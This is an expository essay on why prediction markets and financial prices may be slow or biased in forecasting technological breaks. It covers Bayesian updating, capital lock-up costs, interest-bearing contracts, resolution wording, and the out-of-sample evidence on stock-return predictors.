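It is easier to predict that traders will err than to predict in which direction. The one-factor trader underestimates how long a change will last. In the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues that *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reviews, people instead overestimated how much movements in a series would persist, and their long-term forecasts were more biased than their short-term ones. Three older language models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not show this bias when forecasting one step ahead, but did at longer horizons. Assuming that traders always underestimate the trend is therefore not enough to correct a long-dated market price.

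### How long a rational market takes

Traders can be late even when their model includes the truth. Suppose they give a 5% chance that a capability has moved to a faster trend, and that each quarter's data are four times as likely under the faster trend as under the old one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four each time:

| Quarters of data | Odds on the faster trend | Probability |
|---|---|---|
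| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |

The traders have made no mistake, but they take three quarters to conclude that the faster trend is more likely than not. If they had started at 1%, they would have taken four. Weak evidence causes longer delays than a low starting probability does. If each quarter's data favour the faster trend by only 1.5 to 1, traders who start at 5% need eight quarters.

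Traders who reacted faster would be wrong more often. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 such markets have a faster trend, and that a strong quarter has an 80% chance under the faster trend and a 20% chance under the old one. The first quarter would be strong in 400 of the markets with a faster trend and in 1,900 of the others, so traders who bought heavily at that point would be wrong about five times out of six. Three strong quarters in a row would occur in 256 markets with a faster trend and 76 without one, which gives the 77% in the table.

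With a prior of zero, however, the odds start at 0 to 1 and stay there when multiplied by four, so the traders would never change their minds. In practice, they would attribute each strong quarter to luck.

### Low odds, wrong models and unimagined events

A market can miss a change because traders gave it low but fair odds, because they used a wrong model, or because nobody had thought to describe the event. These three cases should be judged differently.

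Low odds on a paradigm shift are not a failure if they are fair, as in the earlier example of twenty breaks priced at 5%, but they are a failure if traders used a wrong model and the price left out available information. It is hard to tell which happened from a single case, because a price of 5% just before a breakthrough fits both explanations. Across many cases, the difference shows in how prices respond to new evidence. Fair prices adjust immediately, so nobody can expect to profit from buying late, whereas prices based on a wrong model keep erring in the same direction, and late buyers make money on average.

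Acting on a wrong model can also keep people from seeing evidence against it. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) analyses a person who changes models only when the data are sufficiently more likely under a rival model than under the current one. Ba finds that a wrong model can persist against every rival, including the true one, if it leads people to act in ways that produce only the data it predicts. In her example, an investor who is extremely pessimistic about shares stays out of the market and sees nothing to contradict the belief, while an extreme optimist buys and gradually learns how shares really perform. Similarly, if every funder thinks a technical method is hopeless, nobody pays for the experiment that would show otherwise, and traders have no result to react to.

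Switching models at the first opportunity can also be a mistake. Ba finds that someone who compares enough rival models may abandon even the true one, because one of the rivals will fit the noise better.

Prediction markets cannot price an event that nobody has thought of, because there is no contract on it. Traders in 1953 could not have bet on the lithium-7 reaction that made Castle Bravo so powerful. Hong and colleagues describe a 1949 psychology experiment that illustrates the difficulty. People could recognise ordinary playing cards after seeing them for an instant, but struggled to identify a red six of spades even with about ten times as long to look. Once they knew such cards existed, they recognised them as easily as the others.

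Theorists have tried to extend Bayes' rule to such cases. Ba cites a proposal by Ortoleva in which people adopt a different model when they see something their old one had ruled out, and another by Karni and Vierø in which people can add new possibilities to those they already consider. Both describe how people might recover from a surprise, but neither explains how they could anticipate one.

Contracts on outcomes partly avoid this problem, because traders can bet that a capability index will pass 60 by a certain year without imagining the new method. A share price similarly covers every possible future without listing any of them. Traders can allow for unknown causes by checking how often past trends have broken. This works only if the index still measures something useful after the change, and the price doesn't show what the change will be.

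### Whether one better trader can correct the price

A natural objection to this view is that a market can be accurate even if only one trader has the right model, because that trader will profit from the others' mistakes and push the price towards the truth.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, make this argument precise for event contracts. Their traders follow the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Traders with logarithmic utility in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model bet the same way, so the price is again the average belief weighted by wealth. Each time a contract settles, money moves to the traders who gave the outcome a higher probability, and Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove that it moves exactly as Bayes' rule would move belief.

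A trader's share of the money therefore acts as the market's prior for that trader's view. Suppose one trader holds 5% of the money and correctly expects a faster trend, while everyone else rules it out. Each quarter, a contract pays out if the reading is strong, which this trader considers 80% likely and the others consider 20% likely. After one, two and three strong readings, the trader's share rises to 17%, 46% and 77%, the same figures as before, so the market's forecast can improve even if no trader changes their mind.

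Over any series of contracts, the market's total error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome, exceeds that of its best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for traders with logarithmic utility, that the market will do as well as its best member given enough data. The guarantee doesn't help if nobody with money has the right model, because w is then zero and the bound is infinite.

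Even a trader with the right model may lack the capital to move the price far enough. If the price is 5% and the better-informed trader puts the probability at 80%, they need 60% of all the money in the market to move the price to 50%. Following the Kelly rule also takes unusual nerve, since in the first quarter of the example the trader has to stake 74% of their wealth on a single contract. Many real traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this reduces their weight in the price proportionately. If the trader with 5% of the money bets a fifth of the Kelly amount and everyone else bets in full, the trader's weight drops to about 1%.

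Traders also need patience, because wealth moves between them only when contracts settle. Three successive settlements take nine months with quarterly contracts but thirty years with ten-year ones, and shares have no settlement date. Someone who bet against Amazon in 1998 because of its low margins would have used the figures that analysts later adopted, but would have had to bear losses until the end of 1999 to profit.

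The number of traders with the wrong model matters too, though they don't have to be a majority. In the 2021 draft, Molavi and colleagues add investors who can use models of any complexity, and find that even a fairly small group of investors limited to simple models has a disproportionate effect on returns. An investor who plans to sell next year has to forecast what other people will pay then, as well as what the asset is worth, so better-informed investors partly go along with the others' mistakes. This is a serious problem for shares and currencies, but a smaller one for an event contract near its deadline, because a trader can ignore other people's opinions and hold the contract until it settles.

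## The view that contract design keeps traders' beliefs out of the price

Holding a contract until it settles ties up money, sometimes for years. On this view, such costs can make a bet not worth making, even for traders who expect a change, so the price stays where it was.

### The cost of locked-up capital

Suppose a contract settles in ten years and pays $1 if some event has happened by then. A trader puts the chance at 60% and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, while the money behind the contract earns nothing. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, work out when such a trader will take part. If q is the trader's belief, p is the price of Yes, and b is what $1 would have grown to elsewhere by the settlement date, the trader buys

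Yes only if q > pb, and No only if 1 − q > (1 − p)b

Over ten years at 5%, b is about 1.63. The trader therefore buys Yes only below 37 cents (0.60/1.63) and No only below 25 cents (0.40/1.63), which is when Yes is above 75 cents. If Yes is priced between 37 and 75 cents, the trader buys neither.

If Yes last traded at 50 cents, nobody who puts its probability between 19% and 81% has a reason to bet at that price. News could move every trader's estimate from 20% to 80% without causing a new purchase. The most that anyone would offer for Yes would rise from 12 to 49 cents, so someone watching the standing offers might notice the change, but only if traders posted any.

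Lock-up costs more for traders who back the likelier outcome, because their side of the contract has the higher price. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, credits this point to a 2012 model by Antweiler. If Yes costs 20 cents and is underpriced by two cents, a buyer can expect to gain 10%. If it is overpriced by two cents, a buyer of No must pay 80 cents and can expect to gain only 2.5%. Traders therefore have less reason to correct an overpriced long shot than an underpriced one, and prices drift towards 50%, as Page and Clemen found for distant events on the Intrade exchange. Since technological breaks are usually long shots, lock-up is more likely to make contracts on them overpriced than underpriced.

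Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, cite a Polymarket contract, "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", on which No traded at about 96 cents for months. That price implied about a 4% chance of Yes, which few traders can have believed. A buyer of No would earn 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, roughly what a savings account might pay.

To measure this discount, Gebele and Matthes used contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and had not later collapsed. The prices implied that traders wanted an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on which of the highest prices the estimate used. Near-certain contracts tend to be more underpriced the further away settlement is, and allowing for that return removed 48% to 88% of this tendency. However, any real doubt about the outcomes would inflate the estimated discount, and the correction improved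 Brier scores by less than 1% at every horizon.

The price can also be accurate when the range in which nobody corrects it is wide. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders, so he knew the true probability of each event. Moving settlement from four days to two years away added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, whereas Antweiler's model would predict about six. The larger effect was on the share of their wealth that traders put into the market, which fell from 75% to 17%. Language models may trade more rationally than people do, and two years is much less than ten, but the result suggests that lock-up reduces participation more than it distorts the price.

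### What interest changes

If the exchange pays interest, the trader can spend it on more of the same contracts. At 3.5% a year, 100 contracts become 141 over ten years, which reduces b from 1.63 to 1.15. The table shows the limits for the same trader, who gives the event a 60% chance and needs a 5% annual return.

| Years to settlement | No interest: buys Yes below | No interest: buys No when Yes is above | 3.5% interest: buys Yes below | 3.5% interest: buys No when Yes is above |
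|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57¢ | 62¢ | 59¢ | 61¢ |
| 5 | 47¢ | 69¢ | 56¢ | 63¢ |
| 10 | 37¢ | 75¢ | 52¢ | 65¢ |

Several platforms now pay interest. Kalshi pays 3.50% on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on its ForecastEx contracts. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026 its list had thirteen events, all political, so traders holding positions on technology earned no interest.

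In Maresca's simulations, interest removed about 83% of the effect of the longer horizon on accuracy and brought participation back up to 62%. Real traders have reasons to be more cautious than simulated ones. Rates vary (Kalshi was paying 4.05% when it introduced interest in October 2024), so nobody can count on today's rate for ten years. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current value, so, as Maresca points out, someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on $250 instead of $500 if the price falls to 25 cents. A trader who expects 8% a year from stocks would still pay no more than 39 cents for Yes in the ten-year example.

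Gebele and Matthes also worry that paying interest on only some events could backfire. A trader who holds both Yes and No on a listed event earns the 4% with little risk, and may then demand a higher return from unlisted contracts. They do not yet see this clearly in the data.

Another remedy is to release the money early. If only one of three candidates can win, No on the first and No on the second must together pay at least $1. On some Polymarket events, a trader can convert the pair into that dollar plus a Yes on the third candidate, and only the Yes has to wait for settlement. With eight outcomes, this can shrink the discount on a near-certain No to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be. Gebele and Matthes found that prices on such events stay closer to $1. The method could work for a question about which year a breakthrough will come, but not for a single yes-or-no question,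 because there is no second No to pair with the first.

### Payoffs that are worthless when they arrive

Interest does not help if the money is useless when it arrives. Suppose the ten-year trader thinks that, if the event happens, there is a 50% chance money will be useless afterwards. A Yes contract then has a 30% chance of paying something they can use, and their limit falls from 37 to 18 cents. Their limit for No doesn't change, because No pays only if the event hasn't happened. Even if the exchange paid the full 5% interest the trader needs, they would pay at most 30 cents for Yes, although they consider the event more likely than not.

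*Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that savings could lose their meaning in an extreme utopia as well as in a catastrophe. A break that merely makes people richer can have a similar effect. A dollar is worth half as much to a trader with logarithmic utility when their wealth is twice as large, so an event that left them twice as rich as they would otherwise have been would also reduce their limit to 18 cents. Unlike lock-up, which pulls prices towards the middle, this effect always lowers the price of Yes.

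One solution is to pay in something that keeps its value. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* mentions Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges, which would be valuable in exactly the worlds where the disaster happens. Another is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. But Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that this was primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan.

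Sumner's question is a serious problem for treating such bets as forecasts. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes newer terms that double his money in less than four years, a return of about 19% a year. Someone who could borrow from a bank at 8% would do better to take the loan, no matter how likely they thought extinction was, because they wouldn't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The terms may therefore reflect the pessimist's access to credit more than their beliefs, although others have applied the same reasoning to economy-wide interest rates.

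### Thin trading, limits and fees

A trader with a worthwhile bet still needs someone to take the other side. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who profit from better analysis. Event contracts have little to offer savers, because one trader's gain is another's loss, and gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament. Without savers and gamblers, sharps can trade only with one another, and most stay away. Hanania, in *Prediction markets need prestige*, notes that prediction markets have since become popular, which refutes the article's main thesis. But gamblers' preference for quick results still counts against a contract that settles in ten years.

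Position limits discourage research by capping what a trader can earn from it. Hanson's imaginary neutrino laboratory had to stake about $15 million to gain $400,000. With a limit of $25,000, the gain would have been less than $700, and the laboratory would not have run the experiment.

Fees depend on where people trade. Interactive Brokers charges no commission, and Polymarket charges nothing on geopolitical markets. The MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet's help page, *How to trade predictions*, lists a 4% charge on every Polymarket trade made through the wallet, plus a variable fee of up to 7%. A single 4% fee is minor compared with ten years of lock-up, since it lowers the most the trader would pay for Yes only from 37 to 35 cents.

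### When the wording is the problem

Traders are paid according to what the resolution source reports, so they have to forecast the source as well as the event. Suppose a trader is 60% sure that a break will happen. They think the named source has a 70% chance of recognising it by the deadline, and a 5% chance of reporting one that didn't happen. The chance that Yes pays is

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 44%

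The contract is worth at most 44 cents to this trader, even if it settles tomorrow. The price also responds less to news. When the trader's belief rises from 20% to 60%, that maximum rises only 26 cents, from 18 to 44.

A poor source can also push the price up, if traders expect it to count things that most people would not. The contract follows its named source regardless of what informed people agree happened, as one on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad did. This risk is greatest for a paradigm shift, because the exchange has to choose the source before anyone knows which institutions will understand the new field.

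### A parallel case: democratic decline

In March 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* applied several of these arguments to politics. The essay followed nine questions about American democracy, such as whether Donald Trump would attempt a third term, from October 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast moved by three percentage points, while political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch had lowered their rating of American democracy from 67 to 53 out of 100. The essay attributes the difference mainly to lock-up, but also criticises the wording of the questions. One question on civil war requires 500 combat deaths within six months, and only deaths after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act count. On another question, a suggested change to the criteria lowered the forecast by 18 points.

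The argument about wording is fairly convincing, but the one about lock-up is weak. A commenter objected that a change in probability can't be compared with a change on a 100-point rating scale, and that the savings-account argument doesn't apply to most of the questions. Five were on Manifold, where people bet play money, and three were on Metaculus, where they stake nothing. The only real-money contract, on Trump winning in 2028, was on Polymarket, which was paying 4% on that event. Tying up play money can also keep a trader from betting on other questions, but Manifold had long offered loans to reduce this problem.

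The three Metaculus forecasts are a useful comparison because they involve no capital. Two did not move, and the third moved eight points towards optimism. Capital lock-up cannot explain these results. As the commenter noticed, lock-up should also make unlikely disasters look too likely, which is the opposite of what the essay's thesis needs.

The figures also have problems. The experts' ratings fell between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the essay's first reading of the forecasts. The essay also gives 26% as the October forecast that Trump's second term would be "the end of democracy as we know it". Its predecessor, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, recorded 48% for the same day. If 48% is correct, that forecast fell by 25 points instead of three. In the same months, the forecast that the United States would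 remain a liberal democracy fell by 29 points. The first fall implies a better outlook for democracy and the second a worse one, which fits the complaint about wording better than the claim that nothing moved.

### Selling early and chaining short contracts

A common reply to the lock-up argument is that traders can sell before the ten years are up. This works if other people are likely to change their minds soon. Suppose the trader buys Yes at 37 cents, and within a year new evidence persuades everyone else that the chance is 90%. With nine years left, a buyer who needs a 5% annual return would pay up to 58 cents, so the trader could make a profit of more than half the purchase price. Lock-up is therefore much less of an obstacle to an insider who expects an announcement next month than to someone who expects others to take years to be persuaded.

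If no news arrives, a buyer who also believes the event is 60% likely would make the same calculation and pay 39 cents after a year, giving the first trader only their 5% return. *Don’t interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* argues more generally that in an efficient market the discount applies at every date, so the chance to resell doesn't remove it. Interactive Brokers also warns that exiting a position efficiently depends on liquidity and the prices available at the time.

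Buyers of Yes have a shorter wait if the contract pays as soon as the event happens. If the trader expects the event in year five, their limit rises from 37 to 47 cents. Buyers of No still have to wait until the deadline.

The other reply is to replace the ten-year contract with a series of one-year contracts on intermediate steps. For each contract, the range of prices at which the trader would neither buy nor sell is only about five cents wide, even if the trader's stake earns no interest. This reply is also more promising for events that might make money worthless, because the contracts can pay out while money is still useful. Fees matter more, however, because a 4% charge every year costs nearly as much as locking up the money for ten years.

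Chaining works best when people agree on the steps in advance, as they might for a machine that has to pass a known series of tests. It is less suitable for a paradigm shift, which may bypass the expected steps. Small pricing errors also compound. If five steps each have a 90% chance, given the one before, the chance of all five happening is 59%, but if each is priced two cents too low, at 88 cents, the product is 53%.

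Contracts on later steps may have to be conditional, so that traders get their money back if an earlier step fails. A commenter on the October essay pointed out that this can make lock-up worse. If the earlier step has a 20% chance of succeeding, then 80% of the time the trader's money sits idle until the exchange returns it, and the trader earns nothing from their prediction about the later step.

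## How predictors of asset returns perform on new data

The longest record of forecasts tested on new data comes from the stock market, where researchers have more than a century of prices. The market price itself is one kind of forecast. Another is a rule that a researcher fits to past data to predict how the price will change, for example that shares do well after dividends have been high relative to prices. People who summarise the record by calling markets efficient in-sample but failing out of sample are confusing the two.

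Asset returns usually look predictable in past data, which suggests that the market is inefficient. Much of that predictability disappears when the predictors are tested on new data, and the market then looks efficient.

Predictors that fit past returns would do worse on new data even if no researcher mined the data and every investor were rational, as Martin and Nagel (2022) show in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*. Data mining is the more obvious explanation, because researchers who try enough rules will find some that fit by luck.

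### Why past returns look predictable

In Martin and Nagel's model, investors value many companies, each with a long list of known characteristics, such as its size or its debts. Each characteristic has a fixed effect on dividend growth, but nobody knows how large that effect is:

dividend growth = sum of (each characteristic × its effect) + noise

The investors know the form of the formula and how large such effects tend to be, and they update by Bayes' rule. They are indifferent to risk and the interest rate is zero, so the return on a share is the error in their forecast. This removes Fama's objection that nobody can test efficiency without a theory of what the price should be.

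The large number of characteristics makes growth hard to forecast. With 1,000 companies and 1,000 characteristics, an ordinary regression fits the last period's growth perfectly, including the noise. Its forecasts have errors with twice the variance of the noise. An investor would do better by ignoring the characteristics, unless they explained more than half of the variation in growth.

Good investors therefore shrink their estimates towards zero. Suppose companies with a certain characteristic grew by six points more than others over the last decade. Investors know that such effects average zero and that half of the variation in the estimates is noise, so their best guess is a three-point effect, and they price the shares accordingly. If the true effect is five points, the shares will do better than expected, and if it is one point, they will do worse. Given what investors know, the two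 are equally likely, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on either.

An analyst who looks back ten years later also has the returns from the second decade. If the true effect was five points, the analyst will find that the characteristic "predicted" returns. Hundreds of errors like this will not pass for noise, though a single one might.

The standard test squares the estimated effect of each characteristic on returns and adds up the squares, scaled so that each would contribute 1 on average if investors had known the truth. Under Martin and Nagel's formulas, the average contribution is between 1.20 and 1.25 when investors have learned from four periods of data, each lasting roughly a decade.

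| Characteristics (1,000 companies) | Average total if investors knew the effects | Average total when they had to learn | Total above which the test rejects efficiency | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 18.3 | about 15% |
| 500 | 500 | 603 | 553 | about 90% |

In the second row, the investors' errors are no larger relative to the noise, but there are enough of them to detect. Martin and Nagel found the same pattern in simulations, where a test that should wrongly reject efficiency 5% of the time did so more than 90% of the time once there were over 500 characteristics, even after four periods of learning.

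Few researchers test 500 characteristics at once, so Martin and Nagel also simulated researchers who each tested one. They set the standard of proof so that, if investors had known the true effects, there would be only a 5% chance of 20 or more discoveries. When investors had to learn the effects, the chance was 25% with 50 characteristics and about 80% with nearly 1,000. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve the problem, because past returns really did follow the discovered patterns, even though investors could not have known it at the time.

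### Why tests on new data keep their meaning

In an out-of-sample test, the analyst has only the information that investors had at the time. The analyst estimates a rule from returns up to some date, then uses it to choose which shares to buy and which to sell. In the model, the average profit is zero, because if companies with the characteristic have just beaten expectations, investors have also seen this and raised their estimate of its effect.

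Likewise, a rule fitted to later returns does not, on average, predict earlier ones. Martin and Nagel warn that this result may depend on their assumption that growth follows the same process in every period.

The test is useful because its result changes when investors make mistakes. When Martin and Nagel simulated investors who underestimated the typical size of effects, and so shrank their estimates too far, the analyst's rule made money on new data. When investors shrank their estimates too little, the rule lost money. A profit on new data is therefore a sign that investors are either making a persistent mistake, such as using too simple a model, or being paid for taking risk, whereas an in-sample pattern can arise without either.

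The average profit is zero across many possible histories, but an analyst has only one, and luck can push its average away from zero for a long time. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow for this. Researchers can also build variables today that traders lacked at the time, for instance by having computers read thousands of company filings. A rule that uses these variables to "forecast" 1975 returns doesn't show that anyone in 1975 missed an opportunity.

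To limit the second problem, Martin and Nagel ran their own test using past share prices, which investors had always had. Their 238 predictors were each US share's monthly returns from two to 120 months earlier and the squares of those returns. When they fitted a regression to the whole period from 1971 to mid-2019, it showed several well-known patterns, such as momentum, the tendency of the past year's winners to keep winning. They then estimated the relationship over 20 years at a time and applied it to the following month. In their 2020 slides, *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data*, the average share of variation explained on new data was about a third of the in-sample figure. Most of this predictability came from the early decades, and there was almost none in recent years. One possible reason is that investors several decades ago couldn't process so many numbers.

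### Forecasting the whole stock market

An older dispute concerns the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. The simplest forecast for next year is the average premium up to now. Researchers judge any other rule by how much it improves on that:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the rule) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

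Suppose the premium is 20% one year and −10% the next, and the historical average is 5% both times. The average misses by 15 points each year, so its mean squared error is 225. A rule that forecasts 8% and then 6% misses by 12 and 16 points, so its mean squared error is 200 and its R² is 11%. A rule that forecasts 2% and then 4% misses by 18 and 14 points, and its R² is −16%. A negative R² means that an investor would have done better to use the historical average than the rule.

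*A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) applies this test to the best-known predictors, using annual data that go back to 1872 in some cases and end in 2005. The table shows some of the results, with R² adjusted for the number of variables.

| Predictor | In-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
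|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to share prices | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings relative to share prices | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to existing capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| New shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.2% | +2.0% | −15.3% |

In the annual tests, only the last of these had statistically significant success on new data, and much of that success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. A regression that used nearly all the variables together had an in-sample R² of 13.8% and an out-of-sample R² of −139%. Its typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than the error from using the historical average as the forecast.

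Welch and Goyal also tried a method that compared every combination of variables each year and used the one that had forecast best so far. Its R² was −22.5%. The method relied on out-of-sample records, but a record becomes in-sample data once someone uses it to choose a rule. The same happens when someone picks a forecaster or a trading platform because it has the best history.

A predictor can also be built with hindsight. One variable in the study measures how far consumption is from its usual relationship with wealth and income. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.8% when Welch and Goyal estimated that relationship from the whole period, but −4.3% when they used only the data available at each date. The forecasting regression was out of sample in both cases, but the first version of the variable used data from after the forecast date.

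A common objection is that these tests have low power, meaning that they often miss real relationships, because a rule estimated from only 20 years of data will be inaccurate. Welch and Goyal reply that this would make rules perform badly at first and improve as data accumulated, whereas theirs performed well early and badly late. They also simulated data in which the link between book value and returns was stable. When the link was significant in-sample, the rule also beat the average by a significant margin on new data 67% of the time. The rule's failure in the real data is therefore some evidence that the relationship was unstable or never existed, though a one-in-three chance of missing a real relationship is still high.

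### What a small R² is worth

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argued that no sensible investor would follow a regression blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices, but the regression linked high earnings to low returns, so it forecast that shares would return less than Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson assumed that investors would replace an estimated effect with zero if it had the wrong sign, and would also replace any forecast that shares would return less than bills with a forecast of equal returns. These restrictions never made the forecasts worse and nearly always improved them.

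They did better still by taking the size of the effect from theory. If a company's share price grows in line with its business, its expected return is

dividend yield + (share of profits it keeps × return on its capital)

If the dividend yield is 3% and firms keep half of their profits and earn a 6% return on capital, the forecast return is 6%. For several versions of this approach, the monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%. For regressions that estimated the effects freely, it ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. The theory assumes steady growth, which is too simple to be true. Campbell and Thompson note that a false restriction can still improve a forecast if it removes more noise than it adds bias, which is also why shrinkage works.

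An R² below 1% can be useful to investors, depending on how well they do without it. Campbell and Thompson compare it with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return (the return above the interest rate) divided by the standard deviation. For monthly US share returns since 1871, the square is 1.2%, so a rule with an R² of 0.43% would raise an investor's average excess return by about 36% (0.43/1.2). Some of the gain is compensation for taking more risk, and trading costs would reduce it. Claims of a 10% R² are doubtful because, by the same reasoning, it would multiply the average excess return roughly tenfold.

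Their case has weaknesses. They used full-sample estimates to help decide which signs were right, which introduces a little hindsight, and the advantage over the historical average was smallest in the most recent period, from 1980 to 2005. But they do show that a failed regression doesn't establish that returns were unpredictable, since the rule may have failed because of how the researcher estimated it.

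Later data have mostly supported the sceptics' view. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined 29 newer variables from 26 papers using data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the others did poorly on new data. A few still worked reasonably well.

An earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists the results by variable, with data to 2020. The proportion of new shares, the one significant success in the earlier annual tests, now has a negative R² in both versions of the annual test (−15.7% and −0.3%). Accruals, the part of reported profits that companies have not yet received in cash, have the best result, with an R² of 16.7% in one version and 12.5% in the other. Investment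 relative to capital, which failed the earlier annual test, has an R² of 2.3% with quarterly data. These relationships may be real, but with 46 variables compared, about two would pass a test at the 5% level by luck, and only data from after 2020 can show which ones did.

### What happens after publication

A rule that predicts returns may stop working once it is published. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 variables that earlier researchers had found to predict which shares would do better than others. They compared the returns from trading on each variable in three periods: the original sample, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that had earned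 1% a month in the first period would have earned 0.74% in the second and 0.42% in the third.

The first fall, of 26%, happened before most traders could have read the research, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of data mining. One reason it is only an upper limit is that, on Martin and Nagel's argument, some of the fall could come from investors correcting honest errors. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 points to traders who acted on the published findings.

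About two-fifths of the original return remained after publication. Data mining can't easily explain this, but investors' mistakes aren't necessarily the cause. Returns were higher among shares that are risky to bet on or costly to trade, where traders have less reason to trade on a known pattern until it disappears.

Rules for interpreting event contracts could also become less accurate after they are published. If somebody publishes good evidence that long shots on an exchange are overpriced by three cents, traders can sell them until the gap is too small to be worth trading on. A reader who still subtracts three cents from the price will then get an estimate that is too low.

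A predictor's failure on new data is evidence that the market is efficient, in the limited sense that traders could not have profited from that rule. It doesn't show that prices were close to what the assets turned out to be worth.

### Prices as forecasts

Forward exchange rates and commodity futures prices can be tested more directly as forecasts. A forward exchange rate is a price agreed today for currency that will change hands later, and a commodity futures price is the equivalent for goods such as oil or wheat. Both are usually compared with a no-change forecast, which assumes that the price for immediate delivery will stay the same.

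The best-known test is Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They compared the leading economic models and the forward rate with a no-change forecast of the dollar's value against other major currencies up to a year ahead. None reliably beat the no-change forecast. The models failed even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates and money supplies, which no real forecaster would have had.

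Charles Engel and Steve Pak Yeung Wu found in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (2024) that standard models now explain movements in the dollar well. The models fit poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and Engel and Wu attribute the improvement since then to better monetary policy. This doesn't overturn the 1983 result, because explaining a movement with data from the same period is much easier than forecasting it. But it shows that a relationship can strengthen as well as weaken when the process behind the data changes.

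Results for oil are also mixed. In 2010, Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian found that futures prices tended to predict the oil price less accurately than a no-change forecast. Reinhard Ellwanger and Stephen Snudden reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*.

The poor results are not evidence that these markets are inefficient, partly because a forward rate is not a pure forecast. Suppose a pound costs $1.30, one-year dollar deposits pay 5% and one-year pound deposits pay 3%. The one-year forward rate then has to be close to 1.30 × 1.05/1.03, or about $1.325. Otherwise, a bank could borrow in one currency, lend in the other and lock in a profit. The forward rate is above today's price because dollar deposits pay more interest than pound deposits, and this would be true even if every trader expected the pound to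 fall.

Oil futures have similar complications. Refineries may pay extra for oil they can use immediately when stocks are low, which pushes today's price above the futures price even if nobody expects oil to get cheaper. Producers may also accept a low futures price to be certain of what they will receive, much as people pay for insurance.

The benchmark, a no-change forecast of the pound, is also a market price. It is today's exchange rate, which already reflects what traders know. If it beats the forward rate, one market price has forecast better than another. An efficient price can also have large errors. If a company is equally likely to end up worth $100 or nothing, the efficient price is $50, which will differ from the final value by $50 in either case.

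Errors that persist in one direction are more suspicious. Forward rates have such errors, as the unusually high short-term returns on high-interest currencies show. Molavi and colleagues attribute those returns to investors using too simple a model, but the returns could also compensate investors for the risk that the currencies will collapse in a crisis.

### When the relationship itself changes

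Nearly all of this evidence is about how well a relationship holds as more data arrive, not how traders respond when it changes. In Martin and Nagel's model, each characteristic's effect on growth never changes, and investors always know how large such effects tend to be.

Their simulation of investors who shrink their estimates too much suggests what a regime change might do. If a new technology made the typical effect larger but investors kept shrinking their estimates as much as before, returns would become predictable on new data until investors adjusted. An out-of-sample test could in principle detect this delay, but it would need many assets and a long record after the change. Soon after a single technological break there would be too little data, and by the time there was enough, investors might already have adjusted.

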